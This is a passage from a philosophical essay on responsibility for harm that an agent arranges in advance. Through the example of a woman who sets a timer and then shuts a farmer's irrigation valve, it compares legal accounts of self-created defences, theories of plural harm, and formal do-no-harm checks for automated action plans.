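Some crimes consist of doing a particular thing rather than bringing about a result. Burglary, for example, requires entering a building, and the hypnotised burglar was responsible only when he visited the hypnotist, before he entered. Moore replies that verbs for such actions are more flexible than they seem, since we take a thing by causing it to move, just as we kill by causing death. Finkelstein and Katz accept this for killing, which a person can do by putting poison in a cup of tea hours in advance. But they think it strains ordinary language to say that someone enters a building by going to a hypnotist. Their objection doesn't apply to the farmer,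 because a no-harm rule forbids causing a result, which makes it more like the law of homicide than the law of burglary.

Causation is the harder question in the drunk man's case. A homicide conviction usually requires the act to be a *proximate* cause of the death as well as a but-for cause. An act is normally not a proximate cause if another person's voluntary act, or a freak event, comes between it and the death. Because a drunk man still has some control over his movements, his own later act might break the causal chain between the drinking and the killing. A defender of the traditional solution can reply that only a responsible act breaks the chain, and that if the drunk man was responsible, we can convict him of the killing. Finkelstein and Katz answer that his act could be voluntary enough to break the chain but not voluntary enough for a conviction.

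Ada falls into a similar gap for a different reason. She shuts the valve freely and deliberately, so if a later act of one's own can ever break the chain, hers does. Yet under the but-for test we can't blame her for shutting it either, because the running timer would have shut it anyway. Perhaps the best reply is that another person's voluntary act breaks the chain because responsibility passes to them. Here responsibility could only pass from Ada at time 1 to Ada at time 2, so if we don't hold her responsible at time 2, we have no reason to relieve her at time 1.

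Freak events raise a related difficulty. In *People v. Decina*, a New York case, a driver who knew that he was epileptic had a seizure at the wheel and killed four girls. An unforeseen seizure would normally clear a driver. If a foreseen one doesn't, then whether he caused the deaths seems to depend on what he knew, and Finkelstein and Katz think that causation should not depend on that. (They acknowledge that some legal philosophers disagree.)

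Robinson sees nothing unusual in basing liability on an earlier act. In his example, a mechanic knows that her accelerator sticks but drives anyway. The accelerator jams, and she kills four children she can no longer avoid. We blame her for setting out. But he expects that without a rule expressly permitting this kind of liability, courts might often find the earlier act too remote from the harm.

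If drinking is the act for which we punish the killer, then he also seems to be guilty of attempted murder as soon as he is drunk, even if he never goes near his victim. He also couldn't earn any credit for changing his mind, because on this view he is like a bullet already in flight. Finkelstein and Katz find both results strange. Robinson accepts the first in at least one case. If the hypnotist refuses to implant the suggestion and goes to the police, the man who asked for it may be guilty of attempted murder. That seems less strange, since asking a hypnotist to make you kill your wife is a much clearer step towards murder than ordering a drink. Ada's first step is clearer still, because once she has set the timer, it will kill the crop without further help. If she then decides not to shut the valve by hand, she hasn't abandoned anything that matters, because the timer is still running.

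There are two reasons not to settle for saying that Ada *attempted* to harm the farmer at time 1. Robinson rejects a similar compromise for the arsonist, made on the ground that burning the farm prevented a greater harm. The compromise would let anyone bent on a crime reduce it to an attempt. It would also measure the harm from too late a point. There was no reason to burn the farm before the man started the forest fire, and measured from then, he has caused the loss of both the forest and the farm. Measured from before time 1, Ada has caused the farmer to lose his crop.

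Finkelstein and Katz also doubt that a man who drinks to work up the courage to kill already intends to kill. Perhaps he only intends to acquire the intention. This seems too subtle. Dimock, arguing against Robinson on a related point, asks how anyone could be more culpable for a crime than by taking effective steps to make himself commit it. (Robinson would in fact convict such a person of the intentional crime, so the two of them are closer than Dimock suggests.)

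### The man who buys the painting

Finkelstein and Katz suggest that the most important objection to the traditional solution may be one they find hard to pin down. There must be some limit to the arrangements for which we blame people, and they complain that the solution doesn't provide one. For example, a man sees a painting he hates in a shop, buys it, and destroys it. Destroying it before he bought it would have been a crime. He bought it so that he could lawfully destroy it, much as the provoker picks a quarrel so that he can lawfully kill. Yet he is obviously not guilty of destroying another person's property.

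A fairly natural limit for a no-harm rule is to ask whether anyone else is worse off than if the agent had never begun the plan. The shopkeeper agreed to sell the painting and has the money, and the buyer destroyed only his own property. But the provoker's victim is dead, and Ada's farmer has lost his crop. Buying the painting removed the harm to its owner, whereas setting the timer only let Ada offer an excuse for the harm. By the same reasoning, she could buy the farmer's crop at a price he liked and then let it die.

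This reply meets the objection in the irrigation case. But it helps little with crimes that have no particular victim, such as lying under oath, and people who think that destroying a great painting wrongs the public will want to count more than the shopkeeper's interests.

### The earlier self as an accomplice

If Alan hypnotises Brian to make him burgle a house, Alan is guilty of burglary even though he never goes inside. On the perpetration-by-means view, we should treat a man who has himself hypnotised in the same way. His earlier self is then an accomplice of the later self who enters the house.

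Finkelstein and Katz think this solves several of the problems. An accomplice doesn't have to perform the forbidden act himself, and his help doesn't have to affect whether the crime happens. The agent's later self remains free to abandon the plan, and many courts would let an accomplice benefit from that change of heart.

But treating one person as two doesn't always give the right answer. Finkelstein and Katz point out that a man who has paid a killer is guilty of attempted murder even before the killer does anything, whereas a man who has bought a weapon to do the killing himself probably isn't. Being an accomplice also usually requires intention, which would leave out people who recklessly made themselves dangerous. The German legal scholar Joachim Hruschka, who rejects this view, gives the counterexample of a witness who takes a drug that lets him lie under oath while he is not responsible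 for what he says. If one person had drugged another to get the same lie, neither would be guilty of perjury, since only the person under oath can commit it and he was not responsible. Treating the witness as two people would therefore acquit him.

The idea fails at an earlier point in Ada's case. The hypnotised burglar's excuse frees him from blame, but he still committed a burglary, so his earlier self can be an accomplice to it. Ada claims that she did the farmer no harm when she shut the valve. If we accept that claim, there is no harmful act to excuse, and her earlier self has none to be an accomplice to.

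When the agent provokes somebody else, two people really are involved. In *What Should We Say about Contrived 'Self-Defense' Defenses?*, Farrell considers the morality of such cases, not the law. A man insults a woman, expecting her to attack him so that he can hurt her in self-defence. The insult is mild and she could control herself, but she decides to teach him a lesson. Farrell starts from the principle that if someone knowingly and wrongly forces you to choose between harming him and being harmed yourself, you may harm him, within limits of proportion. If we look only at the attack, that principle allows the man to defend himself. Once we include his plan, his right to do so is much less clear, because he helped to create the situation, and Farrell considers the view that he and the woman share responsibility for it. But if the man was counting on a reaction that she couldn't control,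 he alone is responsible and has no right to defend himself.

A timer has even less choice than a woman who can't control herself, so none of Ada's responsibility passes to it. If she told the farmer's rival where to find the valve, and he freely decided to shut it, they might share the responsibility. Sharing it seems sensible for at least some backups that are partly arranged and partly found.

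### Hruschka's secondary duty

Hruschka calls his own view the *Ausnahmemodell*, or exception model. People have primary duties, such as the duty not to kill, and a secondary duty not to put themselves in a position where they may have to violate a primary one. Breaching the secondary duty is not punishable by itself. But if the breach leads to harm, the person may not plead the defence that he created.

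Finkelstein and Katz illustrate this with a man who takes a pill that he knows will make him insane and violent. He takes it in front of his intended victim, kills the victim, and pleads temporary insanity. Hruschka would not let him make the plea. We normally attribute an act to someone only if he did it freely, which Hruschka calls ordinary imputation. Under extraordinary imputation, we attribute the killing to the man because he took the pill freely, even though he was not free when he killed. Hruschka applies the model to excuses but does not rule out extending it to some justifications, such as contrived self-defence.

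The secondary duty avoids most of the objections to the traditional solution. Nobody has to argue that visiting a hypnotist is a way of entering a building, or that taking a pill is an attempted murder, because the ordinary rules about what counts as entering or attempting don't apply to extraordinary imputation. Finkelstein and Katz concede that this is partly true "by fiat". Hruschka suspends the rules that create problems for the other views, and they find his reasons incomplete. He also sets no limit that would exclude the buyer of the painting.

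### Why Finkelstein and Katz prefer it

Finkelstein and Katz prefer Hruschka's view because they think the first two approaches, applied consistently, would mean acquitting the people they were supposed to convict. Both approaches judge a course of conduct by judging each part separately. If a man provokes an attack so that he can kill in self-defence, the killing, judged separately, is permissible. So when he provoked the attack, he was only causing himself to do something permissible, and it is hard to see what was wrong with that. The accomplice view has the same problem, since the earlier self is helping the later self to do something permissible.

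Hruschka, as they read him, reasons in the other direction. He disapproves of the whole course of conduct and takes away the defence for that reason. They claim only that anyone who rejects his view will find it hard to avoid approving of contrived defences, not that this proves him right. Part of their case rests on a parallel with deterrent threats. They also want some sense of proportion, so that a man who starves himself until he has to steal a loaf of bread to survive should perhaps keep his defence.

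The argument against the traditional solution isn't convincing as it stands, because it can be very wrong to cause someone to do something permissible. Robinson mentions a Colorado statute under which a person who lies in court to have an innocent person executed is guilty of murder. It would be absurd for the liar to defend himself by saying that the execution was lawful. Similarly, self-defence is permissible because of the attack, and there was no attack before the provocation. Alexander seems right that we can approve of the later act and still condemn the earlier one.

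So the traditional solution survives, provided that the earlier act caused the harm. In the irrigation case it may not have.

### What Ada would have done without the timer

Whether setting the timer was a but-for cause of the loss depends, as before, on what Ada would have done if she had not set it. Suppose she wants the crop dead but obeys the no-harm rule, which includes the but-for test. She then shuts the valve only because the timer has made doing so permissible. Setting the timer is therefore a but-for cause of the loss, and the rule she claims to obey forbids it. If she obeyed the rule at every step, she would not set the timer and would never reach time 2.

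If she would have shut the valve anyway, rule or no rule, setting the timer was not a but-for cause.

| | Ada obeys the rule at time 2 | Ada would shut the valve anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Valve at time 2 if she had set no timer | open | shut |
| Crop if she had set no timer | lives | dies |
| Was setting the timer a but-for cause? | yes | no |
| Was shutting the valve a but-for cause, given the timer? | no | no |

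The four-variable causal model of the irrigation case describes only an Ada who would shut the valve by hand whether or not the timer is set, because her action in the model does not depend on the timer. To model an Ada who obeys the rule at time 2, we would add an equation under which she shuts the valve by hand if and only if the timer is set.

The earlier-act approach has the awkward result that it holds Ada responsible if she has some respect for the rule but not if she has none. In a dispute, her best defence would be that she was determined enough to ruin the farmer even without an excuse. Only she would know whether that was true, and a judge would have little evidence besides her word.

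A defender of the traditional solution could instead apply the NESS test at time 1. On its usual reading, the test counts setting the timer as a cause regardless of what Ada would have done without it. But it also counts shutting the valve as a cause, so anyone who accepts it can blame her for the final act without relying on the earlier one. Alexander would blame both Adas for what they intended at time 1, whether or not the timer caused anything. That may be the right view of punishment, but it doesn't establish whether either Ada broke a rule against causing harm.

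Hruschka's view does better here. We can give Ada a secondary duty not to create circumstances that would let her kill the crop without breaking the rule. She breached this duty by setting the timer, and the crop died, so she may not appeal to the timer. This may not avoid the problem, because the breach matters only if harm comes of it. If that requires the breach to be a but-for cause of the harm, the more determined Ada again escapes responsibility. But the bar is meant to stop people from relying on defences they created, and both Adas are relying on the timer. It would be more natural to ask only whether the agent is relying on a defence she created.

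The bar would also distinguish the timer case from the rival case, which the tests of actual causation did not do. Ada did not send the rival, so she has breached no duty by the time he sets out, and she may point to him. The loan shark arranged no backup either, so anyone who thinks that the loan shark harmed the shopkeeper will still need another explanation of why.

Robinson's main reason for letting the arsonist keep his defence also doesn't apply to the plain timer. Someone has to burn the farm to save the town, but nobody gains when Ada shuts the valve a little before the timer would have. With the brine timer somebody does gain, so there is a real question about what she should do once the timer is set.

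Applying Hruschka's bar to Ada requires one change. Barring a killer from pleading insanity leaves a killing with no excuse, but barring Ada from mentioning the timer still leaves an act that in fact made no difference. The judge therefore has to assess her act as though she had never set the timer. On that assumption, the crop dies if she shuts the valve and lives if she doesn't. But because Ada did set the timer, the judge has to remove both of her acts to reach a course of events in which the crop lives, and is no longer changing one thing at a time.

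## Testing several acts together

Moral philosophers have their own reason to remove several acts at once, although they have mostly been thinking of acts by different people.

### Harm that several acts do together

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines that X and Y shoot him at the same moment and that either shot would have killed him. Neither X nor Y makes him worse off, given what the other does. Parfit concludes that X and Y harm him together, even if neither harms him alone.

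Neil Feit later turned this idea into a general principle. *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities* (Petersson, 2018) states that principle as follows. A plurality of events harms a person if and only if it is the smallest plurality such that the person would have been better off if none of the events had occurred. "Plurality" here just means several events considered together. Feit doesn't think they have to add up to one big event, and he compares them to four people carrying a boat.

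The word "smallest" excludes bystanders. Parfit's example of a bystander is Fred Astaire, who did something unrelated. Parfit would have lived if X, Y and Astaire had all not acted as they did, so without this condition all three would have harmed him together. But he would also have lived if only X and Y had not acted as they did, so the smallest group does not include Astaire.

In the irrigation case, the crop lives only if we remove both of Ada's acts, so setting the timer and shutting the valve harm the farmer together. (If Ada would have left the valve alone without a timer to hide behind, removing the timer is enough. If we let a single event count as a plurality, setting the timer then harms the farmer by itself.)

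The word "smallest" can cause trouble when the agent performs more acts. Suppose the farmer has a reserve tank, and Ada drains it before she sets the timer. The crop would have lived if she had left the tank alone, or if she had neither set the timer nor shut the valve. Draining the tank is the smaller set of acts, so on a literal reading it is the only thing that harmed the farmer. Petersson mentions that Feit refines the principle for complicated cases. The problem doesn't matter much for a no-harm rule, because a judge needs to find only one harmful set among Ada's acts.

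### Petersson's objection

Petersson thinks the principle rests on a mistake about what to compare. In his example, two reviewers advise a journal to reject a paper, and the journal rejects any paper that gets even one negative review. Each reviewer would have advised rejection whatever the other did. If there had not been two negative reviews, there would have been one, and the journal would still have rejected the paper.

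Under Feit's principle, we consider what would have happened if *neither* reviewer had advised rejection. Petersson points out that this is different from what would have happened if the pair of reviews had not occurred. In the closest possible world where the reviews are not both negative, one of them still is. So neither the pair nor either review alone left the writer worse off than he would otherwise have been. Anyone who says that the pair harmed him must give up the idea that harming someone means making a difference to him for the worse, which is the idea that made redundant causes a problem for theories of harm in the first place.

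Petersson also tries to explain why the principle is so attractive. The word "together" suggests coordination. If two accomplices commit a murder, we can often assume that neither would have acted without the other, so without the pair of acts the victim would have lived. The four people carrying a boat are probably like this too, but each of the reviewers would have gone ahead alone.

Petersson considers an observation by Michael McDermott that might help Feit. If two events are unrelated, it sounds wrong to say that one would still have occurred if they had not both occurred, since perhaps neither would have. Petersson replies that the reviewer case rules this out because its description already specifies what each reviewer would have done.

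The article *Plural harm* goes further. It argues that Feit's version and a more recent one by Magnus Jedenheim Edling are both fatally flawed, and it gives general reasons to doubt that appeals to plural harm can solve the problem of redundant causes.

### When one agent performs all the acts

Petersson's objection seems at first to apply to Ada unchanged. If the more determined Ada had not done both things, she would have done one of them, and the crop would still have died. So her plan as a whole seems to have made no difference either.

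But Ada could have left the timer in its box and the valve open, whereas neither reviewer could make both reviews positive. A reviewer who says that the journal would have rejected the paper anyway is citing something outside his control, but if Ada says before time 1 that the crop would have died anyway, she is only predicting her own choice.

Such predictions should not count as excuses, even when there is no backup device. Suppose Ada has no timer but is persistent, and would have come back at time 3 if she had failed to shut the valve at time 2. In the closest world where she doesn't shut it at time 2, she shuts it an hour later. On Petersson's way of comparing, she therefore did the farmer no harm, and the same is true of anyone else persistent enough to try again. Hanna's treatment of Bobby Knight rules out the same excuse.

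Petersson could reply that this changes the subject, since what Ada could have avoided is not the same as what she made worse. That seems right about the word "harm". But a no-harm rule is meant to tell an agent which of her options she may take, so it's reasonable to compare her conduct with another of her options rather than with her own most likely misconduct.

Petersson himself thinks that an act can be wrong because it belongs to the smallest set whose absence would have left someone better off, even if neither the act nor the set harmed anyone. He admits that the wrong then needs some other explanation, and suggests looking at the causal tendencies that each act starts. Setting the timer and shutting the valve each started one that would have killed the crop. He also rejects the principle that people are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to whether it occurred, although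 he still requires that they were causally involved.

So we could reword the no-harm rule without the disputed word. An agent may not perform a set of acts if someone else would have been better off had she performed none of them. This covers Ada's plan, whatever we call what she did to the farmer. It commits us to much less than Feit's principle, because every act in the set must be the agent's own. It also leaves Parfit's original case unsolved. Neither X nor Y could have saved the victim by holding his own fire, so no set of acts by either one breaks the rule.

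### A formal version

Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel turned the removal of several acts into a formal check in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (2019). (A journal version, *Evaluation of the Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, followed in 2020, according to Lindner's publications page.) They work on automated planning, in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. They observed that a planner chooses very many actions, and that judging each one in isolation may make little sense. For instance, a utilitarian who judged one step at a time could never accept a temporary loss for a larger gain later.

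Their main definitions are these:

- A *fact* says that a variable has a certain value, such as crop = dead. A utility function *u* gives every fact a number, and a fact is harmful if its number is below zero.
- *Endogenous* actions are the ones the agent chooses. *Exogenous* actions happen by themselves at set times, provided that their preconditions hold.
- A *plan* is a sequence of endogenous actions that the agent can carry out from the starting state and that ends in a state where the goal is true.

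This notion of a plan is narrower than the one used so far, because the sequence has no branches that depend on events.

Lindner and colleagues don't separately define what it is for a plan to cause a fact. For a single action they use the but-for test. For a plan, they build the causal test into the moral principle:

A plan is permissible under the do-no-harm principle if and only if every harmful fact in its final state would still hold no matter which action or combination of actions was removed from the plan.

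The plan fails if leaving out some or all of its actions would have avoided one of the harms. The test removes an action by replacing it with an empty one that does nothing. If this makes a later action impossible, the test skips that action and carries on with the rest.

A test of a plan should consider what happens without some of its acts, as well as without all of them. Lindner and colleagues consider a plan in which one action ends a harm already present and a second action brings it back. Suppose somebody else has already shut the valve when Ada arrives, and she opens it and then shuts it again. The crop dies if we remove the whole plan but lives if we remove only the second act. The plan therefore fails, because the crop was safe once Ada opened the valve, until she shut it. Not everyone will accept this, as the farmer is no worse off than if Ada had stayed at home. But if we removed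 only whole plans, an agent would be allowed to undo any rescue she had begun.

The check is closely related to Feit's principle. If a plan fails it, removing some set of the agent's acts would prevent the harm, and we can shrink that set until every act left in it is needed. The remaining acts are a plurality of the kind Feit had in mind, except that they all belong to one person.

### Checking Ada's plan

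The irrigation case needs three variables. At the start the timer is off, the valve is open, and the crop is alive. We can treat the crop as lost once the water stops. There are three actions:

| Action | Kind | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| set timer (time 1) | endogenous | none | timer = running |
| shut valve (time 2) | endogenous | valve = open | valve = shut, crop = dead |
| timer fires (time 3) | exogenous | timer = running, valve = open | valve = shut, crop = dead |

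Ada's goal is crop = dead, and her plan is ⟨set timer, shut valve⟩. Let *u*(crop = dead) be −1 and let every other fact have a utility of zero or more. The plan has two actions, so it has four subsets, counting the empty one:

| Removed | After time 1 | After time 2 | After time 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | timer running | valve shut, crop dead | no change, because the timer can't fire |
| shut valve | timer running | valve open, crop alive | timer fires, crop dead |
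| set timer | timer off | valve shut, crop dead | no change |
| both | timer off | valve open, crop alive | no change, crop alive |

The first row gives the actual final state, which contains one harmful fact, crop = dead. The final states in the second and third rows also contain this fact, but the one in the fourth row does not. One row without it is enough to make Ada's plan impermissible.

Ada's plan fails this check however determined she is, whereas the verdict under the approach that blames her only for the earlier act depends on her determination. In the third row, she still shuts the valve because that is the next action in the plan, not because we predict that she would. To describe the more timid Ada, we can add timer = running to the preconditions for shutting the valve. We then have to skip that action in the third row, so the crop survives and the plan fails the check in this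 case too.

It also makes no difference whether Ada could have disarmed the timer with an off switch at time 2, because the check only removes actions she performed and doesn't add others she might have performed. She has no better excuse if the timer would have flooded the field with brine, because the crop is dead at the end of her plan and would have been alive if she had done nothing.

The result is different in the rival's case. His shutting the valve at time 3 is an exogenous action, and Ada's plan contains only ⟨shut valve⟩. If we remove that action, the rival kills the crop, so the crop dies under every subset of her plan and the plan is permissible. The check therefore distinguishes a backup the agent arranged from one she found, which the Halpern-Pearl definition of causation did not do. But it also permits the loan shark to break the shopkeeper's legs before the thugs can. An agent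 who does nothing always passes, since an empty plan has no actions to remove, so the check also permits the officer to stay on the riverbank while his soldier drowns.

Lindner and colleagues also define a stricter principle, which they name after Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics. Under it, a plan fails if *any* other plan, including one with new actions, would have avoided one of its harms. If Ada could have locked the valve against the rival, she would now have to. Every plan that passes this test also passes the do-no-harm test, but some plans pass only the do-no-harm test.

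### Harm as a means

Lindner and colleagues also have a more lenient rule, the do-no-instrumental-harm principle, which permits harm as a side effect but not as a means to the agent's goal. We test whether a harmful fact is a means by leaving the actions in place and deleting that fact from the effects of some of them. If at least one choice of deletions makes the goal fail, the fact was a means.

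Suppose an engineer shuts the farmer's valve to send the water to two other fields. If we delete only the death of the crop, the two fields still get their water, so the dead crop is a side effect and the plan passes this test. But the plan fails the do-no-harm principle, because the crop would have lived if the engineer had not acted. A no-harm rule forbids causing such a loss, so the do-no-harm principle matches it more closely. Ada's plan fails both tests, because the dead crop is her goal.

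One of their examples also involves redundancy. A plan consists of switching on an electric light and lighting a candle, with the goal of making an object visible. Deleting the effect "the room is lit" from only one of these actions can't show whether it was a means to that goal, because the other action still lights the room. In an earlier workshop version, Lindner and colleagues start with a definition that deletes the effect from one action, then use this example to show why that isn't enough.

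Removing the effects of all the acts at once can also miss a difference that some of them make. Suppose a plan presses a toggle switch twice. The light ends up as it would have with no presses, so the result changes only if a single press is removed. The proposed test therefore covers every subset of the acts.

A plan can also pass the do-no-harm test but fail the more lenient one. In one constructed case, a harm will occur whatever the agent does, but her action brings it about early and makes her goal depend on the early harm. Removing her action wouldn't avoid the harm, so she passes the do-no-harm test. She fails the more lenient test because removing only the harm from her action's effects would defeat her goal.

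### How hard the check is

A plan with *n* actions has 2ⁿ subsets of actions. Ada's plan has four subsets, but a plan with 30 actions has more than a billion. Lindner and colleagues prove that the do-no-harm check is co-NP-complete. Roughly, this means that if a plan fails, a critic can show it quickly by naming one harmful fact and one set of actions whose removal avoids it. But no one knows a fast general method for showing that a plan passes, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

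The proof translates a hard problem, 3SAT, into a plan. The task in 3SAT is to choose "true" or "false" for each variable so that a logical formula comes out true. Each variable becomes an action to keep or remove, and the harm is avoidable only if some choice of values makes the formula true.

| Principle | What the check has to examine | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological (no action is bad in itself) | each action once | polynomial time |
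| Do no harm | subsets of the plan's actions | co-NP-complete |
| Do no instrumental harm | subsets of the plan's effects | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | as above, plus simpler conditions | co-NP-complete |
| Asimovian | all other plans | PSPACE-complete |
| Utilitarian | all other plans | PSPACE-complete |

These are worst cases, since a judge who already suspects a particular pair of acts can start with that pair. It is much harder for an agent with a long plan to prove in advance that no combination of her acts will be harmful.

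A planner searching for a permissible plan faces the same difficulty at every step. In *Moral Planning*, a master's project supervised by Lindner and Mattmüller, Benninger (2018) describes a search program that gives each partial plan a penalty for the avoidable harms it has caused so far. The program can't discard a partial plan just because it has a penalty, since a later action might undo the harm and the do-no-harm principle applies only to the final state.

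That last feature is a weakness, because Ada could flood the farmhouse, drain it, repair it, and still pass the test. To fix this, Lindner and colleagues suggest adding a fact that becomes true when the harm happens and stays true forever. They note that one of the two do-no-harm rules for plans that Weld and Etzioni proposed in 1994 already prohibited temporary harm.

### Pairs of events in a sequence

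Sarmiento and colleagues use removal for a different purpose, to identify cases of overdetermination before deciding which event was the cause. They use "overdetermination" in the wide sense, which includes preemption. On their definition, two events overdetermine an outcome if the outcome in fact occurs, still occurs when we remove either event alone, and doesn't occur when we remove both. Testing for this takes four simulations, which correspond to the four rows of Ada's table.

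Checking one pair takes time proportional to the number of time steps, and checking every pair multiplies that by the square of the number of events. This is much faster than searching all subsets, but it misses larger combinations. If Ada sets two timers and then shuts the valve by hand, removing any two of these acts leaves the third to kill the crop, so no pair passes the test. Sarmiento and colleagues suggest first removing some other set of events and then testing the pair, but finding the right set to remove requires searching through subsets again. The check by Lindner and colleagues handles the second timer without this extra step, because one of the subsets it tests is the whole plan.

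Sarmiento and colleagues' definition differs in three other ways. They remove events from a policy, so the agent's remaining acts can depend on the state she has reached. Under the timid Ada's policy, removing the timer at time 1 means she does nothing at time 2, so the crop lives and the pair no longer counts as overdetermination. Their definition also ignores who performed the events, so it would pair Ada's act with the rival's. Finally, it requires the outcome to happen at the same time in each simulation. If the crop would have died an hour later under the timer, we would have to choose a later outcome, such as the farmer finding it dead at harvest.

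Sarmiento and colleagues also require events that we can remove without putting something else in their place. Both of Ada's acts meet this requirement. But if a driver at a junction must turn either left or right, we can't remove her left turn without saying what she does instead. They set such cases aside.

Most of their paper sorts overdetermination into six types, according to whether and how one causal path interrupts the other. A small difference in how a case is described can change its type. In a standard example, two bridges have collapsed across a river and a boat has to stop. If an obstacle in front makes the boat stop, this is late preemption, because the boat never reaches the second bridge. If the boat stops because the river is blocked, the same story can belong to any of several other types.

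Ada's case is similar. In the model above, her hand prevents the timer from firing, which makes it a case of early preemption. If the timer instead fired when the valve was already shut, it would be a case of trumping. Philosophers disagree about how to describe causes in such cases, but the four simulations have the same results on either description. We can therefore apply a rule that relies only on removal without settling the dispute.

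### Later work on ethical planning

Some later systems build on the work of Lindner and colleagues to explain a plan to its user. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2020) describes a system in which the user suggests a change, the planner makes a new plan that includes it, and the system reports how the two plans compare under a chosen principle. In the paper's example, a care robot could either lie to an elderly man to make him exercise or beg him to. Under the deontological principle, only the plan that includes lying is impermissible.

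Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, replaced the removal test with a much simpler one, in which a plan causes a fact if the fact is true at the end and some action in the plan had it as an effect. A planner can track this by adding a marker for each bad fact that records whether one of its own actions produced it, so it doesn't need to search through subsets. In a user study, explanations based on these principles helped people understand a robot's moral reasoning.

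Ada also fails this simpler test, because the crop's death is an effect of shutting the valve. But she fails it in the rival's case too, because the test ignores what would have happened otherwise. The result also depends heavily on how the modeller describes each action. Their formalism has no exogenous actions, so the timer firing is not a separate event. If Ada sets the timer and walks away, the test will miss the dead crop unless the modeller lists it as an effect of setting the timer.

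*Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) is about where the rules come from. An expert supplies a planning problem and some general principles, such as beneficence and privacy, and a large language model helps turn them into specific rules. The user can then review and rank the rules before giving them to a planner. This may save a lot of work, since writing such rules by hand is slow and they vary from one setting to another. But if one of the rules were "do not cause the loss of a crop", someone would still have to choose between the removal test and the simpler test.

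### What the checks leave out

These checks assume that the planner knows how every action will turn out. Krarup and colleagues state this assumption in their 2020 paper, which covers only deterministic actions and a known starting state. Suppose Ada's timer works nine times out of ten. Once it is running, the crop has a 90% chance of dying, and shutting the valve raises that to 100%. If we remove only the act of shutting the valve, the table can't show whether the crop lives or dies. The definition by Lindner and colleagues gives only a yes or a no, but a natural extension would compare probabilities. Shutting the valve would then account for 10 percentage points of the risk, and the whole plan for all 100.

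Their do-no-harm principle also uses only the sign of a fact's utility, so a scratch and a death count equally. Worse, it considers each harmful fact separately. Suppose a surgeon saves a patient's life but leaves a scar, and the modeller has given the scar a negative utility. The scar wouldn't exist without the operation, so the principle forbids the operation, even though the patient would have died without it. Feit's principle avoids this problem because it depends on whether the person would have been better off overall. A no-harm rule should probably remove sets of acts, as Lindner and colleagues do, but compare how each person fares, as Feit does. That rule would permit the operation and still condemn Ada.

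Neither change would help with acts that the modeller left out of the plan. If the model starts at time 2, with the timer already running, the timer's firing is an exogenous action, like the rival's arrival. Ada's plan is then ⟨shut valve⟩, and the crop dies whether or not she shuts the valve, so she passes the test.

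## Deciding which acts belong to the plan

To include the timer in Ada's plan, we have to start the model before time 2, but it is hard to say how long before. Suppose that years ago Ada told a local newspaper how well this farmer was doing, and the interview made the rival jealous. If we count the interview among her acts, the crop would have survived if she had neither given the interview nor shut the valve. The rival, whom she has never met, would then count as a backup she arranged.

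Defining the plan too widely can also excuse Ada. Suppose she dug the channel that first brought water to the farm. If we remove everything she ever did, the farmer has no crop to lose, so her acts as a whole left him no worse off. This excuse works only if the test removes the whole plan at once. Lindner and colleagues check every combination of acts, so they still find the pair that matters, the timer and the hand. Under their check, adding acts to a plan can make it fail, but a plan that already fails will still fail.

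### Judging the largest option

We might avoid drawing a boundary by judging the most complete course of action open to the agent, then judging the acts within it on that basis. Portmore (2016) defends a view of this kind in *Maximalism vs. Omnism about Permissibility*. On his definition, one option entails another if the agent can't do the first without doing the second. For example, baking a pumpkin pie entails baking a pie, and setting the timer and then shutting the valve entails shutting the valve.

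Suppose a feature F, such as having the best consequences or harming nobody, makes an option right. Under *omnism*, we check every option for F. Under *maximalism*, we check only the maximal options, which are roughly those that no other option entails. Any other option is permissible if and only if, and because, a permissible maximal option entails it. Portmore thinks that nearly all existing moral theories are omnist and need revising.

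Portmore argues from the problem of act versions, which Lars Bergström and Hector-Neri Castañeda noticed in the 1960s. A doctor can give her patient a proper dose of a drug, an improper dose, or no injection. The proper dose would be best, and the improper one would kill him. But she despises the patient's race and is forming the intention to kill him, so if she injected him at all, she would give the improper dose. If we judge each option by its consequences, she ought to give the proper dose and also ought not to inject him, but she can't do both. Portmore's solution is that she may inject him, because one way of injecting him is the best thing she could do.

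An omnist can reach the same verdict by redefining F as "entailed by a maximal option that is morally optimal". Portmore objects that the best complete option would then be permissible because an optimal option entails it, rather than simply because it is optimal. This is a fair complaint about the explanation, but someone who only wanted the right verdicts could accept the redefinition.

Campbell Brown's *Maximalism and the structure of acts* (2017) states the problem more generally. It can arise whenever permissibility carries over from an act to the acts it implies but the feature F does not. Earlier writers mostly took the formal structure of this relation between acts for granted. Brown argues that examining it gives maximalism a stronger defence.

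A course of action may harm nobody even if it implies an act that would do harm. If the timer has an off switch, Ada could set the timer and then switch it off, which would harm nobody. This course of action implies setting the timer. But if she would in fact leave the timer running, setting it would kill the crop.

Maximalism handles Ada's case well at time 1. If the timer has no off switch, she has four complete options, and the crop survives only if she neither sets the timer nor shuts the valve. No permissible option includes setting the timer, so she may not set it. We reach this verdict without deciding which of her acts form a plan. Maximalism also doesn't rule out everything else she does that day. She may post a letter that morning, for example, because she could have posted it and left the farmer's water alone.

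But omnists can also condemn Ada by saying that she may set the timer or shut the valve but not both, just as a person may drink or drive but not both. Portmore's problem arises when the whole is permissible but a part of it isn't. In another of his examples, either of two drugs alone would kill a patient, but the two together would cure him. Ada's case is the reverse, because neither of her acts makes a difference by itself, but if she does both, the farmer loses his crop.

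Maximalism is limited here because an agent's options lie ahead of her. At time 2, the timer is running and has no off switch, so Ada can only shut the valve or leave it, and the crop dies either way. She can no longer choose whether to set the timer. Maximalism therefore extends the plan forward as far as her choices go, but gives us no way to include acts she has already performed.

### Gustafsson's objection

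In *Combinative consequentialism and the problem of act versions* (2013), Johan Gustafsson objected that maximalism goes wrong when the same acts turn out differently depending on when the agent formed the intention to do them. He proposed that the alternatives should be all the exhaustive combinations of acts that the agent can perform together.

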